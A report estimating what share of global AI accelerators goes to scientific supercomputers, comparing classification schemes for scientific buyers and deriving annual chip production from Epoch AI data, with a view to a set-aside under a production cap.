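# The share of the world's AI accelerators that goes to scientific supercomputers

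## What the share measures and why a production cap makes it matter

An accelerator is a chip that performs the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, whereas an ordinary processor (a CPU) works through a few long and varied sequences of instructions. Graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, AMD's Instinct chips and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are all accelerators. Technology companies buy most of them, to train and run artificial intelligence. National laboratories, weather centres and universities buy them too, for high-performance computing (HPC), the use of large computers for simulation, modelling and data analysis in science and engineering. The science share is the fraction of the world's accelerators that goes to scientific users.

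An accelerator, properly, is the whole package that a buyer orders, and it can contain more than one GPU. The Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee consists of thousands of nodes, which are separate computers on a shared fast network. Each node has one 64-core CPU and four AMD MI250X accelerators, according to *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems for faster-than-real-time precipitate aging predictions* (2026), a materials-science paper whose calculations ran there. Each node has 512 gigabytes of GPU memory, at 64 gigabytes per GPU, which makes eight GPUs (author's arithmetic, 512 ÷ 64), two in each MI250X. A count of GPUs can therefore be double a count of accelerators for the same machine. Accelerators need a CPU to feed them work, and some newer packages include one. Nvidia's GH200 "superchip" joins a CPU and a GPU, and still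 counts as one accelerator.

Vendors sell the GH200 as AI hardware, but *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (Welch, Laughton and colleagues, 2025) reports that it is also an excellent general-purpose computer and ran biological simulations about ten times as fast as an older Nvidia V100. Because it suits both kinds of work, laboratories and AI companies compete to buy it.

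### What scientists run on them

A climate simulation divides the atmosphere, land and ocean into cells and computes how each cell changes over a series of short time steps. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) used cells 1.25 km across, with steps of 10 seconds for the atmosphere and 60 for the ocean. They ran the atmosphere and land on the GPU half of each GH200 and the ocean on the CPU half, exchanging energy, water and carbon between the two every ten simulated minutes. The model tracks nearly a trillion numbers, which fill 8 tebibytes of memory before any computing starts.

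On 20,480 GH200s of JUPITER, a machine in Jülich, Germany, the model ran at 145.7 simulated days per day. At that rate, the team's planned 13-month simulation would take a little under three days, and a 30-year one about 75 days (author's arithmetic from the 2025 figure: 395 ÷ 145.7 and 10,957 ÷ 145.7). Real runs would probably take longer, since Klocke and colleagues timed only three simulated hours, left out the start-up and wrote no results to disk. On 2,048 GH200s, the fewest that could hold the model, it reached 32.7 simulated days per day. Ten times the chips therefore gave about 4.5 times the speed (author's arithmetic, 145.7 ÷ 32.7). A climate group accepts that inefficiency because a slower run would make studies spanning decades impractical.

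Molecular simulation, by contrast, mostly uses few accelerators at a time. The program follows every atom in, for example, a protein surrounded by water, works out the forces between the atoms, moves each atom slightly and repeats. A typical simulation covers nanoseconds to microseconds of physical time. Welch and colleagues tested systems of 21,000 to 3 million atoms and ran every GPU test on a single GPU. They consider this the best arrangement for most such work because spreading one simulation over several GPUs is worthwhile only above roughly 10 million atoms, and researchers usually want many repeats of a small simulation. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025), however, reports tests of one molecular dynamics code on up to 8,192 nodes of Frontier, or 32,768 accelerators (author's arithmetic, four per node).

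The third kind of work is itself AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trains a model called AIFS on records of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. Repeating this step forty times, with each prediction as the input to the next, gives a ten-day forecast. *AIFS* (2024) reports that training the first version took about a week on 64 GPUs and that a ten-day forecast takes two and a half minutes on a single Nvidia A100. *Beyond Resolution* (2025) records that ECMWF has used the model operationally since February 2025.

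Other forecasting models took more chip time to train than AIFS, which used 448 GPU-days. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) lists 28 days on 32 TPUs for Google DeepMind's GraphCast and about 12,300 GPU-days for Huawei's Pangu-Weather. One day of the JUPITER climate run used 20,480 chip-days. The AIFS and JUPITER figures are the author's arithmetic (64 × 7 and 20,480 × 1), with no adjustment for differences between chip generations. According to the acknowledgements in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), two European computing bodies, PRACE and the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, gave the ECMWF team access to the public supercomputers Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain for work on a later version. A chip that trains a neural network can therefore still count toward the science share, which depends on who uses the accelerator rather than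 which program it runs.

### Double precision and the TOP500

Many simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, called double precision or FP64. It keeps about sixteen significant digits, so rounding errors stay small over millions of steps. AI training does not need this precision and runs much faster on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

Most public information about scientific machines comes from the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest computers whose operators have run a test called Linpack and submitted the result. The list began in 1993 and includes only general-purpose systems (TOP500, 2026). In the test, the computer solves a large system of linear equations. Solving for n unknowns takes about ⅔n³ operations, and dividing that number by the running time gives the computer's speed. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second and an exaflop is 10¹⁸. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires full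 64-bit arithmetic and forbids emulating it in software with integers. TOP500 acknowledges that no single number reflects a system's overall performance.

The list is a poor census of accelerators. In the November 2026 edition, only 291 of the 500 machines had any, and the fastest, China's LineShine, runs on CPUs alone, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports. The list also covers only machines whose owners chose to submit a score, as The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* stresses.

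### How a commercial AI data centre differs

Governments and universities own most of the leading scientific machines. Public research centres run seven of the ten fastest machines in the June list in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the Italian energy company Eni runs two, and Microsoft runs one (author's count). It is debatable whether Eni's machines, or El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, count as scientific. Hyperscalers own most commercial AI capacity. These are companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta that run very large data centres for their own services and for cloud customers.

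The commercial sites are far bigger. JUPITER, the fastest machine in Europe, had 23,536 GH200s when Klocke and colleagues used it. The two largest AI sites that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had the computing power of 2,120,369 Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). That is about 90 times JUPITER's total (author's arithmetic, counting one GH200 as one H100, which is roughly fair because both contain an Nvidia Hopper GPU).

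Commercial sites train models for their owners or tenants and answer requests from those companies' customers. Research groups with unrelated problems share a scientific machine, and its operators account for their time in node-hours, one node running for one hour. Lux, which Oak Ridge opened to users in November 2026, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026) reports from the laboratory that about half go to the Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's programme for AI in science, and the rest to AMD, the department's partner in the machine. So even a national laboratory's computer may not be used entirely for science.

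Laboratories also make large purchases years apart. Oak Ridge expects its next flagship, Discovery, in 2028, six years after Frontier first topped the TOP500 list. Commercial buyers take delivery continuously, and ITPro cites an Epoch AI estimate from February 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The November 2026 TOP500 had 27 new systems, the fewest ever. ITPro attributes this to hyperscalers buying up scarce components, but the TOP500 statement it quotes says only that growth has shifted towards "AI factories". A gap between large public purchases could also explain the low number, so one edition of the list is weak evidence that laboratories are already being crowded out.

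### The fraction, and what changes it

In general form:

science share = accelerators going to scientific users ÷ all accelerators

The share's numerator and denominator must use the same unit and the same period. The flow share covers accelerators shipped in one year, while the stock share covers all those installed at a given date.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose chipmakers ship 1,000 accelerators in a year. Scientists buy 40 of an older type at $20,000 each, and AI companies buy 960 of a newer type at $40,000 each. The newer chip does four times as much low-precision AI arithmetic as the older one but half as much FP64 arithmetic. At the start of the year, 600 accelerators are already running, 60 of them in science, and nobody scraps any during the year.

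| Quantity (invented, year 1) | Scientific users | All users | Science share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| Dollars spent | $0.8 million | $39.2 million | 2.0% |
| AI computing power shipped (older chip = 1) | 40 | 3,880 | 1.0% |
| FP64 computing power shipped (newer chip = 1) | 80 | 1,040 | 7.7% |
| Chips installed at year's end | 100 | 1,600 | 6.3% |

The author calculated the shares from the invented inputs. The first four rows describe the same purchases, yet the share ranges from 1 percent to nearly 8 percent. None of the rows is wrong. Scientists bought cheaper chips that suit simulation, so their share is small when measured in money or AI computing power and larger when measured in FP64 computing power.

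The measured size of real machines also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. CHIE-4, a SoftBank system in Japan with Nvidia B200 chips, scored 135.4 petaflops on Linpack in the June 2026 list, 7 percent of El Capitan's 1,809. On a companion test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, it scored 3.3 exaflops, 20 percent of El Capitan's 16.7 (both percentages are the author's arithmetic). Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) rates Lux at 317 petaflops in FP64 and 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, about 63 times as much (author's arithmetic, 20,000 ÷ 317).

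The period a share covers matters as much as the unit. In the invented example, the stock share fell from 10 percent to 6.3 over the year but stayed above the 4 percent flow share because it still included older purchases. Suppose that in year 2 chipmakers ship 2,000 accelerators and scientists buy none because they are between supercomputer purchases. The flow share drops to zero, while the stock share is still 2.8 percent (100 of 3,600) and the flow share over both years together is 1.3 percent (40 of 3,000; all author's arithmetic). National laboratories buy irregularly, so a flow share for a single year can mislead badly, and an average over several years is safer.

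### Why a cap would make the number matter

A production cap is a legal or treaty limit on how many accelerators, or how much computing power in accelerators, manufacturers may make in a year. Some proposals for restraining AI include one. Under a cap, laboratories on fixed public budgets would compete for fewer chips against much richer buyers. Five American hyperscalers already owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 statement quoted by ITPro. A government could protect research with a set-aside, which reserves part of the capped output for scientific users. Officials would have to base its size on what scientists buy now, because past purchases are the only countable record of need, although they show what laboratories could afford rather than all they could have used. The present share would not carry over unchanged, however.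 If a cap halved the invented year-1 output to 500 chips, a 4 percent reserve would leave science with 20 chips, and keeping its original 40 would take 8 percent. If the cap instead halved AI computing power, to 1,940 units, the same 40 chips would need a reserve of only 2.1 percent (author's arithmetic, 40 ÷ 1,940).

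## Which buyers count as science

Calculating the 4 percent reserve in the invented example requires first deciding which 40 chips went to scientists. For real machines that decision is often open to dispute, and the organisations that publish the main figures have each made it differently.

### Three existing classifications

Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500, give each machine an "area of installation". Of the 19 fastest machines in their June 2026 file, 11 are labelled Research, two Academic, four Industry and two Others (author's count). The labels follow ownership only loosely. LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and MareNostrum 5 in Spain all belong to the EuroHPC programme, yet Leonardo is labelled Academic and the other two Research. Microsoft's Eagle, part of a commercial cloud, is labelled Industry, as are oil companies' machines, but the AI cloud company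 Nebius is under Others. The TOP500's description of its list mentions a "field of application" but gives no rule for assigning it. The categories have also changed over time. WikiChip Fuse's *TOP500 50th List Anniversary* lists six, including government and classified but not Others.

Hyperion Research, a market-research firm, classifies systems by the work they run. It counts a system at the buyer's own site as high-performance computing (HPC) if at least half of the system's work is HPC. It defines HPC broadly, including modelling and simulation by scientists and engineers as well as financial analysis, animation, server-based gaming and business intelligence. It leaves out systems that cloud providers buy to host customers' work, and tracks HPC users' cloud spending separately.

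In 2024 Hyperion, which already counted AI servers at traditional HPC sites, added "AI-centric servers" from suppliers such as Nvidia and Cerebras to its HPC total. These servers often go to large companies with no history of HPC. The addition raised Hyperion's estimate of the server market by 36.7 percent. The HPC total can therefore include a company's language-model server that runs no simulations, and the "at least half" rule applies to only part of the total.

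Intersect360 Research, a competing firm, divides the market mainly by type of buyer. *Five Big Questions for HPC-AI in 2025*, by its chief executive (Snell, 2025), describes five segments that use accelerators. Hyperscale AI covers the hyperscalers, and AI clouds covers firms such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing. Sovereign AI covers data centres that a government owns or controls and that focus on AI independently of HPC. HPC-AI covers non-cloud systems that might do either HPC or AI work, including many national laboratory machines. Enterprise AI covers organisations' systems that do only AI.

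There is no segment for HPC alone. Snell explains that "There is not enough HPC without AI to warrant tracking." His survey supports this for companies. Of 393 with a budget for HPC or AI, 338 had budgets for both and only 15 had one for HPC alone. All the companies were in the United States or Europe and had revenue of at least $10 million, so the survey provides little evidence about national laboratories. Hyperion's *Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 94.8 percent of the sites surveyed use AI or soon will. But neither result shows how the work is divided between AI and simulation, and a site that uses some AI may still spend most of its time on simulation.

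In June 2025, Intersect360 Research's *AI Market Surges 121% to $193B Worldwide in 2024* (2025) listed HPC-AI separately. A year later, the firm's *AI Infrastructure Market Grew 60% in 2025* (2026) put it inside enterprise AI, a segment that had previously excluded HPC by definition. The enterprise AI total now includes national laboratories' machines as well as retailers' chatbot servers. The "enterprise AI" figures for the two years therefore cover different groups of buyers, and neither gives science's share.

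### Owner or workload

Underneath these schemes lie two principles, who owns a machine and what it runs.

A machine's owner is usually publicly known and seldom changes, and an official can check who it is without seeing the list of jobs. Classifying machines by owner also fits the reason for protecting science under a cap, which is that laboratories have fixed budgets. But an owner can give the computing time to someone else, as Oak Ridge does with about half of Lux, which goes to AMD. Governments also own machines for purposes other than science. Steve Conway, an analyst at Intersect360 Research, described traditional HPC laboratories in Europe receiving additional money to become "AI factories". If government ownership were enough to count as science, a state programme to train a national language model could use up chips meant for climate simulations.

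Classifying by workload avoids that, and it treats a simulation the same way whether a university runs it on its own chips or rented ones. Simulations also have recognisable features besides double precision. *SC24 HPC/AI Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) associates them with small inputs and large outputs, and associates language models with large inputs.

Those features do not separate science from other work. Among HPC-AI users, according to Snell, FP64 accounts for 57 percent of the arithmetic formats in use, and for only 72 percent even in chemistry. ECMWF's forecasting model trains on accelerators much as a commercial neural network does, and a weapons simulation may need the same arithmetic as a civilian one. The hardware does not distinguish science either. Isambard-AI, a university machine built for AI, and ExxonMobil's Discovery 6 are the same HPE model with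 the same Nvidia GH200 chips. El Capitan and Eni's HPC7 also share a model and an accelerator, AMD's MI300A.

Lux is split about equally between science and AMD, so under a threshold such as Hyperion's, a shift of one or two percentage points in that split would move the whole machine in or out of the count. Counting half of its chips would be more accurate and less sensitive to small changes.

A better test of whether a buyer counts as science is who uses the computing time and for what purpose. We infer this from who owns the machine by default, and correct it using the operator's records of computing time where they exist.

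### The narrow, middle and wide definitions

The narrow definition covers supercomputers for open civilian research. Scientists from many institutions can apply to use them and publish their results. Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER qualify.

The middle definition adds the scientific work that public bodies do for their own missions, mainly weather forecasting and weapons simulation. The narrow definition already includes ECMWF's development of AIFS on shared public machines, because that was research, but ECMWF's daily forecasts count only under the middle definition or a broader one.

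The wide definition adds companies' technical computing, such as car-crash simulations and oil-reservoir models. It is close to Hyperion's total before the 2024 addition. It still excludes hyperscalers' own AI work and companies' language-model servers.

Under all three definitions, a shared machine counts in proportion to the time qualifying users get on it. If the operator doesn't report how time is divided, counting the whole machine gives an upper bound.

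Linpack scores give a rough idea of how much the choice matters. Seventeen of the 19 fastest machines in June 2026 had accelerators. The table adds up their scores from the file that Meuer and colleagues compiled, counting each machine's full score under its owner's main purpose.

| 17 fastest machines with accelerators, June 2026 | Combined Linpack score (petaflops) | Relative to narrow |
|---|---|---|
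| Narrow definition | 4,958 | 1.00 |
| Middle definition | 6,975 | 1.41 |
| Wide definition | 8,188 | 1.65 |
| All 17, including commercial clouds | 9,108 | 1.84 |

All figures in the table are the author's calculations. Livermore's El Capitan accounts for 90 percent of the gap between the narrow and middle totals (1,809 of 2,017 petaflops). The wide total is probably too low relative to the others, because companies need not submit their machines and many industrial clusters are too small to rank this high. Among these 17 machines, the Research and Academic labels together cover exactly the same ones as the middle definition, so the labels are a usable first sort for large public machines, despite their inconsistencies. The Industry label is less useful because it mixes oil companies with a hyperscaler.

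### The hard cases

Livermore runs El Capitan for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. TOP500 labels the machine Research, and it would also count as HPC under Hyperion's rule and as HPC-AI under Intersect360's. None of those labels distinguishes secret work from open research. The narrow definition excludes El Capitan because outside scientists generally cannot apply to use it. The middle definition includes it because the work is physics and the funding is public. The table above treats Tuolumne, a smaller Livermore machine, the same way, although a record of its users might justify classifying it differently.

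Oil companies use machines like HPC7 and Discovery 6 to process seismic surveys and simulate reservoirs. The work may be as technically demanding as a university's, but the results serve the company, so both machines count only under the wide definition. Capacity's *AMD powers 41pc of new TOP500 systems* reports that AMD presented HPC7 as an example of growth in European sovereign AI infrastructure. A supplier's description is weak evidence, particularly when governments are spending heavily on sovereign AI. HPC7 is at least well suited to simulation. TOP500 lists it at 5.95 petaflops on HPCG, a test that resembles many simulations more closely than Linpack does, and Aurora at 5.61, although Aurora's Linpack score is nearly twice as high.

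Microsoft's cloud system Eagle ranked seventh on the June 2026 TOP500 list, and TOP500 reported no change in the top ten in November. The rank shows that Eagle can run a scientific benchmark, but not whether scientists use it. Hyperion's rule excludes Eagle, and Intersect360's would place it in hyperscale AI. All three definitions also exclude it, except for any time that qualifying users rent.

Researchers who rent chips pay by the hour, so their use must be converted into a number of accelerators. A university that rents 1 million accelerator-hours in a year uses the equivalent of about 114 chips running continuously (1,000,000 ÷ 8,760). That number can be used in a stock share, which covers all installed chips, but it fits less well in a flow share, which covers chips bought that year, because the cloud company may have bought them earlier.

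Counting only owned machines still leaves out a fairly small share of university computing. In Snell's survey data, academic users ran an average of 8 percent of their HPC-AI work in public clouds and government users 7 percent, compared with 24 percent for commercial users. If chips are proportional to work, a count of owned machines should be raised by about 9 percent for academic users and 32 percent for commercial users to include rented computing (author's arithmetic, 1 ÷ 0.92 and 1 ÷ 0.76). Academic respondents expected their cloud share to reach 18 percent in five years, which would raise their correction to 22 percent (1 ÷ 0.82). These are averages across organisations, so a few very large laboratories could make the true correction quite different.

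Japan's ABCI 3.0 is harder to classify because its operator has several aims. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa et al., 2024) describes it as an open AI infrastructure for industry, academia and government. Users built Japanese language models on earlier versions, and the operator, a national research institute, now wants to support sovereign AI and AI startups. Snell names ABCI as an example of sovereign AI, but the TOP500 labels it Research. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a paper about a privately run Japanese system, calls ABCI a shared national and academic HPC resource and says companies can struggle to get predictable access because they share it with academic users.

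These descriptions are compatible, since they refer to different users of the same machine. The researchers' time belongs in the narrow definition, and a startup's time spent training a commercial model belongs in none of the definitions. Without a breakdown of use, the most that could be misclassified is the whole machine, which makes up only 3 percent of the narrow total above (author's arithmetic, 145 ÷ 4,958). The problem is small for ABCI now, but it may grow for sovereign AI as a whole, which Intersect360 Research forecasts will grow faster than any other segment.

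Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is easier to classify. It meets the narrow definition because it serves the UK's academic and research communities. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) explains that the UK government commissioned it because the country lacked AI-capable machines for open research. AI safety is among its priorities, and many users work through interactive notebooks rather than the job queue of a traditional supercomputer. It could also count as sovereign AI, since News in the Channel's *Now 6 of the Top 10 World’s Supercomputers have HPE-built Systems* describes it as the flagship of a government programme for national AI development. If the government reassigned most of its time to AI companies, most of the machine would no longer meet the narrow definition, even though the hardware would be the same.

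### Which definition fits a set-aside

The middle definition is the best fit for a set-aside. The wide definition would reserve chips for firms such as oil companies, which are poor candidates because they can pay more when a faster machine helps them find oil. It would also encourage other firms to present their AI servers as technical computing. The narrow definition wrongly excludes weather centres, which depend on public budgets just as universities do.

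The weakest part of the middle definition is its inclusion of the weapons laboratories. A government can secure chips for its nuclear programme through defence procurement, and a single purchase the size of El Capitan could exhaust a civilian reserve. Livermore's two machines account for 29 percent of the middle total above (author's arithmetic, 2,017 ÷ 6,975). Officials could use the middle definition to set the size of the reserve but keep the weapons portion in a separate account.

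If ownership were the only test, a public machine could still do the work that a cap on AI chips would be meant to limit. In their 2024 update, Joseph and colleagues put the largest language-model training runs at about 10²⁵ operations. Frontier could complete one in roughly 115 days, assuming, as they do, 10¹⁸ operations per second and perfect efficiency. The set-aside therefore also needs a workload condition that bars large general-purpose models but permits research models such as AIFS. Enforcing it would require access to job records.

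The table below shows how the existing classifications and the three definitions treat each case. Snell assigned ABCI to its segment, and this report's author inferred the other Hyperion and Intersect360 entries from the firms' rules. "Part" means that the case counts in proportion to qualifying users' time.

| Case | TOP500 label | Hyperion | Intersect360 (2025) | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
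| El Capitan | Research | HPC | HPC-AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Eni's HPC7 | Industry | HPC | HPC-AI | No | No | Yes |
| ExxonMobil's Discovery 6 | Industry | HPC | HPC-AI | No | No | Yes |
| Microsoft's Eagle, apart from rented time | Industry | Excluded | Hyperscale AI | No | No | No |
| ABCI 3.0 | Research | HPC | Sovereign AI | Part | Part | Part |
| Isambard-AI | Academic | HPC | HPC-AI or sovereign AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
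| Cloud chips rented for university research | None | Cloud spending | Hyperscale AI or AI cloud | Part | Part | Part |
| Cloud chips rented for industrial simulation | None | Cloud spending | Hyperscale AI or AI cloud | No | No | Part |

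## How many accelerators the world produces in a year

The science share is a fraction of all the accelerators produced worldwide in the chosen period, whichever buyers count as science. No public register of output exists, and most chipmakers do not publish unit sales. The fullest public estimate is probably Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that uses revenue, prices and company statements to estimate the number of chips for each model and quarter. It covers Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. It counts chips delivered to customers, which is close to output but not identical.

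### What counts as one accelerator

Epoch AI counts packages, so an MI250X is one accelerator even though it contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon). Companies do not always count this way. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the company had shipped 6 million GPUs of its Blackwell generation. Epoch concluded from the small print on his slide that he was counting dies, two to a package, which makes 3 million accelerators. Nvidia's most common Blackwell rack holds 144 dies in 72 packages, mounted on 36 "superchips" (calculated here as 72 ÷ 2) that each join two GPUs to one CPU. Dividing a laboratory's accelerators, counted in packages, by a vendor's total, counted in dies, would halve the calculated science share.

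Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 is rated at about 2.3 times an H100, so a million TPU v7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

The table compares six accelerators using quarterly data from Epoch AI's sales table. The author calculated the H100e column by dividing H100e by units, and the prices are Epoch's estimates of what the buyer pays.

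| Accelerator | H100e per package | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.53 | $43,000 |
| Nvidia H20, made for China | 0.15 | $12,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | $4,100 |
| AMD MI250X, used in Frontier | 0.19 | $10,000 |
| AMD MI300A, used in El Capitan | 0.99 | $6,700 |

H100e is based on chips' paper specifications and ignores memory. Epoch AI points out that this matters more for answering users' requests than for training, where raw arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. For example, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. For science, the bigger flaw is that H100e ignores double precision. The MI250X counts as a fifth of an H100, although Frontier's users run demanding simulations on it.

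Measuring production in dollars has a different problem, because prices include the seller's profit. A TPU v6e offers nearly the computing power of an H100 for about a sixth of the price, largely because Google designs the chip and buys it from its manufacturing partner. An MI300A costs about a quarter as much as an H100 (author's arithmetic, 4,100 ÷ 25,000 and 6,700 ÷ 25,000). A laboratory that bought MI300As would therefore have a much smaller share of world spending than of world H100e.

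### Turning revenue into chips

Nvidia publishes its data-centre computing revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold. To estimate the number, Epoch subtracts the small part of that revenue that comes from software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price.

The table below works through Nvidia's fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025. Computing revenue was $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 percent of it, and 97 percent gives $99.2 billion. The H20 accounted for about 13 percent of revenue, and Nvidia reported $11 billion from Blackwell. The rest came from the Hopper-generation H100 and H200. The revenue shares and prices in the table are Epoch AI's, and the other figures are this report's calculations.

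| Product | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $28,200 | 2.67 million | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $12,200 | 1.06 million | 0.16 million |
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $37,200 | 0.30 million | 0.75 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | 4.0 million | 3.6 million |

The H20s make up about a quarter of the chips and 4 percent of the computing power. Price is the main source of error. Epoch estimates that a Hopper chip sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024, and varying the price alone across that range gives sales of 2.4 to 3.0 million chips. Epoch's full model, which also varies the other inputs, gives 2.67 million for calendar 2024, with a range of 2.3 to 3.1 million (author's sums of Epoch's quarterly figures).

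Huang said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The model is about 15 percent low on Blackwell but only 2 percent low on the two generations together (author's arithmetic, 6.84 ÷ 7), so it may be assigning some revenue to the wrong generation. Prices are less certain. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, whereas Epoch's split of the reported revenue gives about $126 billion, or closer to $30,000 a chip. Epoch also fixed its code after finding that it used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended and so underestimated the number of chips.

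Google does not publish TPU volumes, so Epoch estimates them from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies the chips. Broadcom had $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue in fiscal 2024 and told investors that custom accelerators usually made up 65 to 70 percent of it. After subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta disclosed spending with Broadcom, Epoch attributes $7 to 7.5 billion to Google. To estimate the price of each TPU, Epoch adds up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and assembly, then adds Broadcom's margin. At a 60 percent gross margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500 (1,000 ÷ 0.4). The average TPU price in Epoch's 2024 figures is about $3,600, which implies roughly 2 million chips that year (author's arithmetic, $7.25 billion ÷ $3,600).

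This method is becoming harder to use. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip as well as a new TPU. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion in one quarter of fiscal 2026, but we can no longer find Google's share by subtracting that of one smaller customer.

Indirect estimates can be far off, as with Trainium2, Amazon's main AI chip. Epoch first used satellite images of data centres and analysts' reports to estimate total sales of 2.5 million by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch now uses Amazon's number, which it divides into about 300,000 in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second. It is much less sure about Amazon's older chips, estimating that 200,000 to 1 million were delivered in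 2024.

For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, projected about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, Bernstein projected 700,000, and the US Commerce Department projected only 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch settled on 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis gives the most detail. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is the easiest to estimate because its annual report gives its total 2025 sales, 117,436 chips of all kinds. Epoch subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, estimated from that division's revenue, leaving about 110,000 data-centre accelerators.

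AMD does not separate accelerator sales from server CPU sales, so Epoch relies on the company's statement that accelerator revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, and again divides by estimated prices. The MI300A has its own rows in the data, so the totals include El Capitan's chips. Epoch estimates that AMD sold about 110,000 MI300As in 2024, with a range of 78,000 to 145,000 (author's sums), of which El Capitan took 44,500. The estimate may be too high, because the quarterly rows show the largest deliveries in the last quarter of 2024, while Epoch's notes describe sales falling after the third. Any error would barely change the world total, since all the MI300As together are only 1.4 percent of that year's chips (author's arithmetic, 110,000 ÷ 7.9 million).

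### Annual totals

The totals below are the author's sums of Epoch AI's quarterly rows, with Cambricon added and the table's outdated Amazon volumes replaced by the revised ones. For Amazon's older chips in 2024, the totals use the midpoint, 600,000.

| Period | Accelerators (millions) | H100e (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Nvidia and Google only | 2.3 (1.8–3.0) | 1.3 (1.0–1.6) |
| 2024 | 7.9 (5.9–10.3) | 5.1 (4.1–6.3) |
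| January–September 2025 | 7.1 (5.8–8.6) | 9.2 (7.6–11.1) |
| 2025, full year | 9.5 (7.8–11.5) | 13.3 (11.0–16.0) |
| July–September 2026, projected | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 2026, full year, projected | 12 | 33 (27–40) |

For 2023 to September 2025, the low and high ends of each range are the sums of the low and high ends of Epoch's 90 percent intervals. Adding them this way treats every estimate as wrong in the same direction, so the ranges are wider than a true 90 percent interval if Epoch's models are sound. But the Trainium2 revision shows that a model's estimate can be off by more than its stated error.

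The full-year figures for 2025 are rougher because the quarterly table covers only part of the last quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Subtracting 6.7 million for 2022 to 2024 leaves 13.3 million. The number of chips can be estimated from Epoch AI's fourth-quarter spending data, which include $32.0 billion on GB300s and $15.5 billion on GB200s. At $43,000 and $37,000 each, that is about 1.2 million chips. At third-quarter prices, the other $12.6 billion bought roughly 1.3 million cheaper chips. Adding both to the nine-month total gives about 9.5 million. The full-year ranges are as wide, in percentage terms, as those for the first nine months.

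The 2026 rows are projections. Each H100e figure is the one for the same period of 2025 multiplied by 2.5, Epoch's latest growth rate, and the range for the year uses growth of 2 to 3 times. The chip figures use TrendForce's April forecast, in *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026), that shipments of high-end GPUs would grow by about 26 percent. The forecast does not cover TPUs.

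TPUs are the only large product line with published estimates for 2026. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A year earlier it shipped about 780,000, with the computing power of 0.8 million H100s. Computing power thus rose 2.5-fold (author's arithmetic, 2.0 ÷ 0.8), while the number of chips barely changed. In the second quarter, TPU shipments fell to about 485,000 (author's arithmetic, 800,000 ÷ 1.65, from Epoch's growth figure) from 690,000 a year before. The projected 12 million chips for 2026 may therefore be too high.

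### How fast output is growing

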